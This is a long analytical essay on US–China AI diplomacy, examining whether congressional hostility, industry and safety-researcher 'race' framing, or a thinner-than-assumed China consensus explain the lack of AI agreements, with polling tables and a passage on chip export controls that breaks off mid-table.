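In *What Went Wrong?*, James Steinberg, Obama's first deputy secretary of state, takes a careful approach to counterfactual claims like this one. He examines three supposed mistakes of the engagement era: the mild American response to Tiananmen, the WTO decision, and a failed attempt to settle a dispute over a reef in 2012. He chose them partly because somebody had pressed for a different course at the time, which makes the alternatives more plausible. He also warns that bad events after a decision do not prove that the decision caused them, and that many small choices may matter more than a single dramatic one.

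The evidence for the hostility-first view has a gap. Between 2015 and early 2023 Congress voted on trade, investment, Taiwan, Hong Kong and a Chinese balloon, but never on an agreement with China about AI, so its record can't show directly how it would have treated one. There was at least one serious proposal. In its 2021 report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged the United States to seek commitments from China and Russia that only human beings would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The same commissioners wanted the Pentagon to spend far more on AI, and they did not think that hostility ruled out a deal. Biden and Xi made roughly that commitment in November 2024. In the three years between, Pelosi went to Taipei, Beijing broke off talks and the balloon crossed Montana, so hostility is a plausible reason for the delay. Another possible reason is that Beijing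 did not want to discuss nuclear weapons, as it had not for decades.

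## The view that AI researchers and companies made the difference

Critics of the race framing can accept that Congress had turned against Beijing by 2023, but they reply that this distrust was not specific to AI. House members who resented stolen trade secrets and a surveillance balloon had no obvious reason to think that a year's delay in AI would be fatal. On this account, AI researchers and companies began persuading Washington in 2017 that it would be, and so turned AI from one of many disputes with China into the one where compromise seemed most dangerous.

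### How a Chinese plan became an American race

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to keep pace with the leading AI powers by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan covered national defence, so American worries about military AI had some basis in it. It also promised laws, ethical rules and safety assessments for AI, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) picked out its aim of "creating a safer, more comfortable and convenient society". Washington paid more attention to the dates. That November Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, presented China's goals as a forecast, telling a Washington conference that China would catch up by 2020, pull ahead by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030.

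Technology executives soon used Washington's hostility to China to seek government money and argue against regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman warned about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" while requesting billions of dollars from the government, according to *The New Yorker*, whose reporting Transformer cites. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He argued that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would make the country "fall behind Chinese competitors". A press photographer captured his notes, which included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square as part of an effort to court the Chinese government.

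Defence contractors made a more military version of the argument. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces, said that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In this period, Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won one worth $249 million. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The warnings were profitable for the companies, but the Pentagon might not have bought much less AI without them, since generals who see their main rival buying AI will want it too.

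The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence officially endorsed the idea of an AI race with China. Besides Schmidt, the 15 commissioners included a former deputy defence secretary and senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In their final report of March 2021, they wrote that America "must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". They asked Congress to double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and wanted the armed forces ready to fight with AI by 2025. Congress wrote many of their proposals into the annual defence acts.

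The commissioners also wanted a regular US–China dialogue on science and technology, where the two governments could look for joint projects and discuss concerns about particular uses of AI. They proposed separate talks on how AI might undermine stability in a crisis. Washington quickly took up the spending they recommended, but American and Chinese officials did not hold their first talks on AI until 2024. Since the same commissioners proposed both, existing hostility to Beijing is a good explanation for why officials preferred the spending. Another is that contractors backed the spending, while nobody made money from a dialogue.

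### A race that one side can win for good

Apart from Altman's pitch, most of this talk described an open-ended contest over markets and weapons. The idea of a permanent winner came from the study of AI risk. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He presented this advantage as a danger and argued that rival projects should collaborate.

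Other writers drew the opposite lesson, that the United States must develop advanced AI first. That conclusion depends on more premises than its supporters usually state. *counter considerations on ai arms races* begins with the most basic, that AI could give one of today's superpowers such an advantage. The leader must also be able to use its advantage before its rival catches up, steals the technology or goes to war.

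Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, made the best-known case for racing in his June 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness". He expected China's leaders to grasp the importance of AGI before long, called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants, and said the survival of the free world was at stake. He also argued that "a healthy lead" would let America give up some of its advantage to make the systems safe in the most dangerous months, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. He was open to agreements with China, but only after America had won the race.

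*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists the assumptions behind this plan. China must not start a preventive war while it still can. Beijing must then submit to an American safety regime, or America must be able to disarm it without unbearable losses. Washington must still care about safety after it has won, and must not use its monopoly against its own citizens. Aschenbrenner later founded a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. Transformer reports that the fund manages more than $1.5 billion.

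That October Dario Amodei called his plan for a coalition of democracies the "entente strategy", and credited the idea to a draft from RAND, a research organization that advises the US government. Under the plan, rivals that turned down the coalition's offer of shared benefits would face a much stronger military. In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to Palantir's chief executive. By September 2026 the president was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

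In May 2026, Anthropic restated its position in a paper on competition with China. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, compared the company's writing on the subject to religious dogma, with an infallible faith in unquestioned beliefs and no willingness to consider contrary evidence. Dogmatism is a fair thing to dislike, but this criticism is about how Anthropic argues and doesn't show that its position is wrong.

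### Why a final winner leaves less to bargain over

In a rivalry over markets, a country that loses money on a bad deal can make it up in a later one. But if the first country to build AGI dominates for good, a country that signs a limit could permanently lose its independence if the other side cheats.

Some invented figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose that an AI agreement is worth 10 points to the United States because it makes accidents less likely, and that undetected Chinese cheating would do 50 points of harm if AI is an ordinary technology. Signing makes sense as long as the chance of such cheating is below 20% (10 ÷ 50). If cheating would instead do 1,000 points of harm, because it would let China dominate the world, the chance must be below 1%, even if China is just as honest and the inspectors are just as skilled.

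The difficulty of verification is only partly a rival explanation to race framing. Verifying software is hard in any case, but framing the race as decisive also raises the standard that verification has to meet, and can raise it beyond what inspectors could achieve.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing to AGI whatever the other does. Both countries would still rather stop together than race together, so the argument also supports an enforceable deal. They mainly object that these payoffs are wrong, because racing endangers the country that races and makes its opponent more likely to race. If the agreement in the invented example also removed a 5% chance of losing control of AI, a disaster also counted as a loss of 1,000 points, it would be worth 60 points instead of 10, and Washington could accept a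 6% chance of cheating. Enormous stakes therefore rule out a deal mainly for people who count the danger of losing to China but not the danger of losing control.

The second Trump administration offers a rough test of the mechanism. Several of its officials did not believe the AI race had a finish line. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the president's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. People who think this way can bargain over AI, and Sacks preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips rather than Chinese ones. But the two governments still held no official talks on AI safety in 2025. Race framing and risk framing both rest on the belief that AI will soon be extraordinarily powerful, so removing that belief might not have brought an agreement any closer.

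### China as an argument against rules at home

An international limit on AI binds a company only once it becomes a domestic rule. People who invoke competition with China to defeat domestic rules therefore reduce what a president can offer other countries, even if they have no view on treaties. This is the best-documented part of the case against the companies.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's 2023–2024 hearings on AI oversight, finds a theme it calls AI nationalism, the belief that American AI companies promote the country's culture, values and interests. One speaker cautioned against "adopting the Chinese model approach", and Altman linked American values to largely unrestricted development by talking about small businesses. Yet in the same testimony Altman asked Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful models, so in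 2023 a company could still appeal to patriotism while asking for regulation.

The tone hardened the next year, when California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to make companies test their most powerful models for safety. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television advertisements making a similar argument against state laws. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan and cited it in support of every request, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the proposals' warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

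The law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month of extra speed adds more to national security than any safeguard could. For this to be true, an American lead would have to last, but by Abiri's figures the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Writers in Lawfare, an online journal on law and national security, add that AI competition lacks the finish line a race needs, because rivals quickly copy whatever the leader discovers.

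People often used the argument about China, but it is less clear whether it worked. California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite the warnings about China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main objection was that it judged models by their size instead of by the risks of their use. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters said that the country would otherwise lose the AI arms race. The Senate then removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Senators were unusually hostile to Beijing, but worries about child safety and states' rights outweighed the appeal to the race.

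Presidents were more receptive to the argument. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and described the country as being in a race with its adversaries. But presidents can also use the argument to justify decisions they have already made. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks said R1 proved the revocation right, but Trump had promised to revoke the order during the campaign, before R1 existed.

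In the spring of 2026 several people used the race framing to argue against cooperation. At a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists, Senator Bernie Sanders had called for international work on AI regulation. Doug Kelly, chief executive of the American Edge Project, said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Yet the following week *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent in charge.

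The fullest account of the industry's campaign is *When the Chips Are Down*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, published in April 2026. According to Liu's article in Transformer, which draws on it, the paper traces the argument about China through advertisements, white papers, hearings and policy submissions. It sets the argument beside the policies wanted by the people making it, from export controls to military partnerships and lighter regulation. The article adds the contracts, donations and career moves that tied these people to officials. All this is much better evidence of motive and access than of effect.

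### Whether China was in the race

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, arguing that the story of a race to superintelligence was both American and wrong about China. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he writes that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. His *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

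The main evidence is the AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, which Transformer reports never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI applications through the economy, both for growth and to cope with demographic problems. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and the state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI on the American model would require. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, had also raised only around $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

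Some evidence suggests that China is racing to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build it. Beijing has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, so it does not regard their knowledge as ordinary commercial information. A government with a secret programme would be unlikely to announce it in an economic plan. The Chinese term for AGI also translates as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which makes official documents ambiguous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China is not obviously behaving as if it wants to beat America to superintelligence, at least in public. The strongest evidence for that conclusion is the lack of centralized computing, because data centres on that scale are harder to hide than intentions.

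If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, Washington passed up agreements for fear of losing a race to superintelligence that China had not entered, and Beijing would have given up little by joining a mutual promise not to build it. But the same evidence suggests that Beijing would not have pressed for such a promise, since leaders who think of AI as a kind of electricity have little reason to want a treaty against superintelligence. His argument that the real race is between American companies also weakens the case for blaming hostility to China, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have raced each other without China and would presumably have found other arguments against limits on their work.

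His most worrying claim is that the race framing could become self-fulfilling, since Chinese leaders who hear that America intends to dominate the world through AGI have a reason to start building it. Counting votes in Congress would miss this effect because it would appear in Beijing.

### The quarrel over effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to calculate how money and careers can do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophes from AI. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, accuses think tanks close to the movement of using an "open-door policy" in Biden's White House to promote a hawkish agenda by casting AI as the new arms race. It mainly criticizes Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and argues that CSET's members and alumni guided the October 2022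 chip export rule.

Besides CSET and RAND, Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies, and it gave $30 million to OpenAI. Its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Jason Matheny, who founded CSET, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford, served on Schmidt's commission and then worked in the White House. Transformer reports these links even though Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu was a resident journalist when the article appeared, and Hashim edits Transformer. So the main journalistic account of the race framing comes from people whose funder is part of the story. Liu disclosed this, and the article doesn't spare the foundation's grantees, but the choice of how to divide space between them and the companies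 was not disinterested.

CSET's defenders answer that its research made China look weaker. The record largely supports them and is close to the opposite of what Jacobin describes. In December 2019 two CSET analysts, Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold, estimated that the Chinese government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, while people in Washington were quoting figures in the tens of billions. In June 2023 Helen Toner of CSET, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese language models lagged well behind and that regulation would not make America lose its lead.

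After the congressional advisers called for a Manhattan Project in November 2024, effective altruists disagreed online about whether they shared responsibility for the recommendation. One participant thought they did, citing the chip controls as a central example of hawkishness meant to beat China in AI. The same person recalled that many people who worried about human extinction had voiced very hawkish opinions at a recent AI security meeting in Las Vegas. Another remembered CSET under Matheny as firmly against escalation, and said that effective altruists had supported its work because false fears about China made an arms race more likely. This participant conceded that the chip controls were a more doubtful case. Some supporters had liked them because they set China back without speeding up the United States.

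These are the memories of people with a stake in the answer. Still, the two positions are more compatible than either side seemed to notice. Someone who fears a race to AGI has good reason to tell Washington that China is behind, since that removes the excuse for rushing, and also has good reason to want to keep China behind. Beijing would hardly notice the research but would easily see the restrictions.

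### Researchers, executives and defence advisers

Most of the prominent early papers by safety researchers warn against the race framing, which suggests that these researchers were not its main source. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argued that both an AI race and the rhetoric about one were risky, since either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. The paper, dated November 2017, the month of Schmidt's speech, also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build AI that would encourage collaboration. Its argument had support in the field, as shown by the best paper award it shared at a leading conference on AI and ethics.

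Everitt and colleagues, reviewing research on AGI safety in 2018, repeated advice that researchers present AGI less as a winner-take-all race, and observed that "arms race" rhetoric was growing anyway. *Killer Apps* (2019), published by CNAS, the defence think tank that had hosted Schmidt's speech, called the story of an arms race mistaken and argued that the greater danger was a rush to deploy unsafe systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats the race itself as a source of catastrophe, in which each participant acts in its short-term interest and everyone ends up worse off. Even OpenAI, in its 2018 charter, worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". People were asking for a different description of AI when the race description was only months old, so the alternative is more than hindsight.

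The best-known promoters of the framing came mostly from elsewhere.

| Date | Who | Background | What they wanted | What winning meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman | Company leader | Government funding | Reaching AGI first |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg | Company leader | Lighter rules | Keeping the market |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | Mostly defence advisers and technology executives | More spending, tighter controls | Military and economic lead |
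| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Former safety researcher, then investor | Trillion-dollar build-out | Lasting dominance |
| Oct 2024 | Dario Amodei | Company leader, former safety researcher | Fast growth among allies, chip limits for rivals | Lasting lead for democracies |
| Nov 2024 | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Advisers to Congress | A state AGI programme | Reaching AGI first |
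| 2024–25 | Andreessen Horowitz and groups that Meta funds | Investors and companies | No state safety laws | Technological leadership |

The table covers only a selection of famous names, so it can't establish who influenced Washington. Within it, companies, investors and defence advisers account for most of the activity and nearly all of the lobbying against regulation. The two people with a background in safety research both argued for the decisive version, in which the winner keeps its lead permanently. That version also reduces the room for a bargain the most, so the two could account for more of the effect than of the advocacy.

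The charge is therefore a poor description of safety researchers as a profession, though it fits a few influential people with safety backgrounds rather well. People in these groups also work together. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, a prominent safety researcher, wrote with Schmidt and Wang that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. Wang had bought the advertisement about winning "the AI War" less than two months before.

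It is unclear whether the companies needed the researchers. Zuckerberg and Karp made their case well enough by describing an ordinary race with China. Altman was promoting a race to AGI as early as 2017, but he had recommended Bostrom's book on his blog in 2015. Without Bostrom's idea and the people who brought it from Oxford and the AI companies to Washington, officials would still have heard that America was racing China, but they would probably have heard later and less often that the race had a finish line.

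## The view that the consensus on China was thinner than it looked

Some scholars of American foreign policy doubt that Washington had united against Beijing by the early 2020s. People who blame hostility to China for the lack of AI agreements assume that it had, as do people who blame the race framing. If the scholars are right, presidents had more freedom to deal with China on AI than either group supposes, and Washington's hostility does less to explain the lack of agreements.

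David Shambaugh, a political scientist who studies China, wrote that a "quite strong bipartisan consensus" for a tougher policy reached well beyond Congress. In *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) collect several such statements by experts and object that nobody had systematically tested whether the parties agreed. They cite another political scientist, Jessica Weiss, who thought the hardening toward China was "shallower and wobblier than it appears".

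### Who was alarmed, and by how much

In December 2022, Lin and Ralston surveyed 1,270 foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public. The experts included 255 policymakers, who had held fairly senior posts under George W. Bush, Obama or Trump, and 231 think tank researchers. The rest were academics. Everyone rated, from 0 to 6, how much the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of ports, railways and pipelines abroad, threatens American interests. Lin and Ralston chose the initiative because it raises economic, military and diplomatic worries at once.

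Policymakers rated the threat between 0.82 and 1.07 points higher than academics, think tank researchers and the public did. Republicans were more alarmed than Democrats in every group. The gap was widest among policymakers, the group that was supposed to have reached a consensus, at 1.05 points, compared with 0.28 among the public. In think tanks, security specialists rated the threat about half a point higher than their colleagues did, while East Asia specialists rated it 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than other experts.

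These gaps are only differences of degree. Two officials a point apart on a seven-point scale can still support the same tariffs. The policymakers came from past administrations, so the survey can't show how members of Congress or Biden's officials differed. Someone relaxed about a Chinese railway in Kenya may still worry about Chinese chips.

The survey also tested whether Beijing could reassure Americans. Respondents read that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called worries about the initiative in Africa overstated. Some read nothing more, and others read one of three reasons: China was forgiving or restructuring African debts, everyone including the United States could profit, or China was only doing what America does and deserved equal treatment. The debt relief argument, which described something that costs China money, lowered the think tank researchers' ratings by half a point.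 The shared-profit argument lowered the ratings of Republican experts, security specialists and East Asia specialists by about the same amount. The fairness argument backfired, raising the ratings of policymakers and the public by about 0.23 points.

The experiment did not cover AI, but if these reactions carry over to it, Beijing would do better to talk about accidents that could hurt both countries than to complain of unequal treatment over chips. However, none of the three messages reassured the policymakers, who most resemble the people who would negotiate.

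### Agreeing on the threat, disagreeing on the remedy

Ryan Hass, who had worked on China policy in Obama's White House, argued in a March 2019 Brookings commentary that the real divide on China ran between the centre and both ends of the political spectrum. Progressives and nationalists had pulled the debate away from the centre, and security hawks and economic nationalists had joined in to pursue their own concerns. Hass compared this with the early 1990s, when the liberal Nancy Pelosi and the conservative Jesse Helms both wanted to punish Beijing after Tiananmen. That alliance lost when American business eventually persuaded Clinton to take a more pragmatic line.

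People in such an alliance can agree that China is a threat but want different responses. A trade unionist may want tariffs, a human rights campaigner may want sanctions over the Uyghurs, and an admiral may want more ships. None of these demands requires opposing talks about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders voted against normal trade relations with China in 2000, but in 2026 he called for international work on AI regulation.

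The sociologist David McCourt, in *Knowing the PRC*, found similar variety among professional China watchers, whom he sorted into four camps.

| Camp | View of China | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Competitors | A long-term rival | Organize the government for competition |
| Engagers | A difficult but necessary partner | Keep talking, as earlier presidents did |
| Competitive Coexisters | A more authoritarian country, but one that could open up again | Cooperate within a competitive relationship |
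| New Cold Warriors | An enemy in a global struggle | Contain it or cut economic ties |

McCourt treats the camps as simplifications, and some people fit more than one. Samm Sacks of New America is among the Competitive Coexisters. The Strategic Competitors dominated the first Trump administration and Biden's, and accepted that America would have to do some business with Beijing. The New Cold Warriors had less influence in the executive branch but were closer to Congress, and Biden's talk of "responsible" competition alarmed them. A president could therefore more easily find advisers willing to negotiate a political commitment on AI than senators willing to approve a treaty.

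A divided coalition can still block an AI agreement. Relaxing chip controls would anger security hawks, and ignoring repression would anger human rights campaigners. If opponents object for different reasons, a president has more demands to satisfy, which can shrink rather than widen Putnam's win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home.

By 2026, Hass's account fitted the right better than the left. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports a July survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank that has polled Americans on foreign policy for about 50 years. Among Republicans who support Trump's MAGA movement, 63% wanted to limit China's power, while 57% of other Republicans preferred cooperation. But liberal Democrats favoured cooperation more than moderate and conservative Democrats did, by 72% to 64%.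 The poll doesn't show that Hass was wrong about the political debate in 2019, but a progressive wing that is hawkish on China is now hard to find among voters.

### How experts helped to end engagement

McCourt (2022), in *Knowledge Communities in US Foreign Policy Making*, used 134 interviews with American China specialists to explain why engagement collapsed when it did. McCourt accepts that the usual explanations (the policy failed, Trump won, and China grew too strong) are each partly true but finds gaps in all of them. China's growing power can't explain the timing, since neither the 1996 crisis over Taiwan nor the 2001 collision with an American spy plane led Washington to rethink its whole approach. Trump's election can't explain why his administration recruited critics of engagement, or why some officials had started to sound tougher before he won.

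McCourt's answer is that one group of experts displaced another, through three processes.

Debate among China specialists became politicized. They had long disagreed about China, but most thought that cooperation served American interests. That majority began to weaken during Obama's second term, and under Trump the field split into engagers and anti-engagers, with the anti-engagers in government.

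The second was competition for status. Engagers had earned their standing through knowledge of China, nuanced judgement and personal contacts there. Their rivals considered those contacts suspicious and valued bold warnings that could rouse Washington. A change of policy therefore also changed who counted as an expert.

The third, personalization, made the quarrel bitter. Engagers were defending their life's work, while their critics had spent decades outside the mainstream and could now say they had been right. Critics accused engagers of professional bias, and engagers thought the attacks went beyond fair argument.

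McCourt argues that experts influence foreign policy by setting the limits of respectable opinion and by supplying people with the credentials for government jobs. He does not claim that they dictated the new policy, and he rejects "neat causal arrows" from experts to policy. Matthew Pottinger, a former marine and journalist, led the team on Trump's National Security Council that developed strategic competition. Kurt Campbell, Ely Ratner and Rush Doshi continued it under Biden. McCourt links this Democratic group to CNAS, the think tank that had hosted Eric Schmidt's 2017 speech.

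If McCourt is right, experts helped create Washington's hostility to China, so the effects of "politics" and "experts" can't be compared as if they were separate causes. *The China Reckoning*, by Campbell and Ratner, for example, was both a diagnosis by specialists and a step towards the policy they later ran.

McCourt's account gives critics of the race framing only limited support. It shows how a few people with the right credentials can change what Washington considers reasonable, and fellowships later gave AI specialists a similar route into government. But the experts he describes were China specialists who had won by about 2018, before most AI specialists reached Washington. His interviews are also better evidence of how the fight went than of whether it would have happened without Beijing's hacking, island-building and repression. Rivalry over status seems very unlikely to have ended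 engagement if Beijing had kept its promises.

### What the public thought

Public opinion is a separate check on the consensus, although the answers depend on the question. Gallup and Pew ask whether people have a favourable or unfavourable view of China. The Chicago Council asks about policy, offering a choice between "friendly cooperation and engagement" and actively limiting the growth of China's power.

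The table shows the percentage of Americans with a favourable view of China, from Gallup's February polls and *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026).

| Year | Gallup, all adults | Pew, all adults | Pew, Republicans | Pew, Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 44 | 38 | 28 | 45 |
| 2017 | 50 | 43 | 38 | 48 |
| 2018 | 53 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
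| 2019 | 41 | 26 | 20 | 30 |
| March 2020, Pew by phone | 33 | 27 | 23 | 30 |
| March 2020, Pew online | 33 | 19 | 15 | 22 |
| 2021 | 20 | 21 | 13 | 25 |
| 2023 | 15 | 14 | 10 | 18 |
| 2024 | 20 | 16 | 9 | 21 |
| 2025 | 29 | 21 | 16 | 26 |
| 2026 | 34 | 27 | 18 | 34 |

Pew's party columns include independents who lean towards each party. Pew moved from telephone interviews to an online panel in 2020, and the panel's figure was eight points lower than the telephone figure for the same month. The apparent drop between 2019 and March 2020 comes entirely from that change, so Pew's later figures look worse than they should when compared with the earlier ones.

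Polls support Robert Sutter's observation that the public was slower than Washington to turn against China. In February 2018, two months after Trump's National Security Strategy declared engagement a failure, Gallup recorded the most favourable view of China since early 1989. That July, the month the tariffs began, 55% of Americans still called China an ally or friendly. The share who named it as America's greatest enemy rose from 11% in 2018 to 45% in 2021, after three years of trade war and the start of the pandemic. A majority had held an unfavourable view of China in Pew's surveys every year from 2013 to 2016, but voters' mild dislike was easing in 2017, so it can't have forced that year's change of policy.

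Something close to a bipartisan public consensus did form a few years later. In 2023 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 58% of Americans considered China's rise a critical threat, with majorities in both parties and among independents for the first time since 2002, though only 52% of Democrats held that view. In 2024, when asked to choose between limiting China's power and cooperating with it, 67% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose limiting its power. When the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2024) added a third option, doing either one when appropriate, 55% of Americans chose it, including 52% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats. Even at the low point, most Americans in both parties accepted some cooperation when the question included that option.

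Public opinion turned before policy did. Favourable views of China were already rising by early 2025, when Trump was imposing new tariffs, and Trump and Xi did not meet until that October. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reports that the share of Democrats who preferred cooperation rose 19 points in a year to 66%, compared with 33% of Republicans. That was the widest gap between the parties since the Council first asked the question in 2006. The report suggests that Democrats distrusted Trump's version of competition, disliked what tariffs did to prices, and worried more about corruption and democracy at home. These are largely reactions to Trump, so they could fade under another president.

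Republicans did not simply follow their president either. After Trump met Xi, 18% of Republicans had a favourable view of China, down from 23% a year earlier, according to Gallup's *Americans' Views of Canada, Great Britain Drop to New Lows* (2026). In January 2026, Pew found that 44% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats called China an enemy. Among Republicans, 55% of those aged 50 or over did so, compared with 32% of younger ones.

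Kafura found that by July 2026, 57% of Americans wanted cooperation with China and 40% wanted to limit its power. *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years* (Clancy 2026) reports that in Pew's September update, feelings had warmed since 2021 but were still mostly cold. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) reports that in late November, 28% called China an enemy, 32% unfriendly, 17% friendly and 4% an ally. YouGov's wording is close to that of Gallup's 2018 question, so despite the recent warming, Americans are probably still much cooler towards China than when the trade war began.

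### Whether a shallow consensus still constrains

Defenders of the hostility-first view can accept nearly all of this and reply that even a shallow consensus constrains politicians if nobody has a reason to argue against it. American companies had such a reason in the 1990s. By 2019, Hass wrote, key voices in business were giving up their advocacy of better ties because Xi's policies favoured Chinese firms. Candidates competed to sound tougher, and most voters did not treat China as a central concern, so a member of Congress who defended a deal with Beijing risked an attack advertisement and could expect to gain few votes. Supporters of engagement published an open letter in *The Washington Post* in July 2019, but they were mostly former officials and academics, who did not have to win elections.

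The reply is convincing for the years from about 2019 to 2024. It is weaker afterwards, because Democratic voters now prefer cooperation by a wide margin and a Democrat who supports talks has something to gain. Republican voters, meanwhile, give Trump unusual freedom on China. In March 2026, 71% of Republicans had confidence in him to make good decisions about China, Silver and Clancy report, although most of his base wanted a harder line than he was taking. Only 11% of Democrats did, so he could expect little credit from the party whose voters liked the policy.

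There was probably room for modest agreements on AI throughout. Biden and Xi made their promise about nuclear weapons in November 2024, three months after Americans' feelings towards China reached the lowest point in the Chicago Council's records. Official talks on AI safety then stopped for two years while public feeling towards China improved, so public hostility is a poor explanation for the lapse. Better explanations may be the attitudes of officials, whom Lin and Ralston found more alarmed than anyone else, and disagreements with Beijing that had nothing to do with opinion.

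The most important findings for AI are that, in 2025, majorities of both parties still wanted to avoid a war with China and to keep America's technological edge. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs also found that 68% of Americans supported banning sales of sensitive technology to China, although support among Democrats had fallen from 78% to 56% in a year. According to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026), a December 2026 Brookings report again found agreement on avoiding war, while Republicans put more weight than Democrats on keeping America's advantage. Third Way (2026), a centre-left think tank, found that 69% of Americans wanted to work with China where the two countries' interests align, a position few people would object to.

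An AI agreement touches both goals, and how AI is described affects which one people apply. A hotline for AI accidents looks like a way to avoid war. A limit on how fast American companies may build AI looks like giving up the edge, and describing AI as a race makes more proposals look that way. If the consensus on China was thin, the description mattered more than the hostility-first view implies, because fewer politicians had already made up their minds. It would have mattered least for a treaty, which would need the votes of Republican senators whose most committed supporters still want to limit China's power.

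## Whether AI arguments changed the chip export controls

Chip controls are the policy that AI arguments most plausibly changed. Training a large AI model takes thousands of advanced chips, American companies design nearly all of the best ones, and several of the officials who cut off China's supply in 2022 had spent years studying AI. The controls also affect the prospects for agreement with Beijing. Drawing on interviews with former officials, Chivvis (2026), in *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, identifies the controls, the war in Ukraine and Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as the three disputes behind the crisis in relations in autumn 2022. If AI arguments led to the controls, they also contributed to that crisis.

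But Washington had been cutting off Chinese technology companies for years by then, usually for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Sanctions, theft and telecoms, 2015–2020

Before Biden took office, the Commerce Department restricted exports mainly through the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that no one may supply with American goods without a licence.

| Date | Target | Action | Main reason |
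|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2015 | Four Chinese supercomputing organizations | Entity List | Suspected work on nuclear weapons |
| Apr 2018 | ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker | Seven-year supply ban, which Trump reversed within three months | Breaking sanctions on Iran and North Korea, then lying about it |
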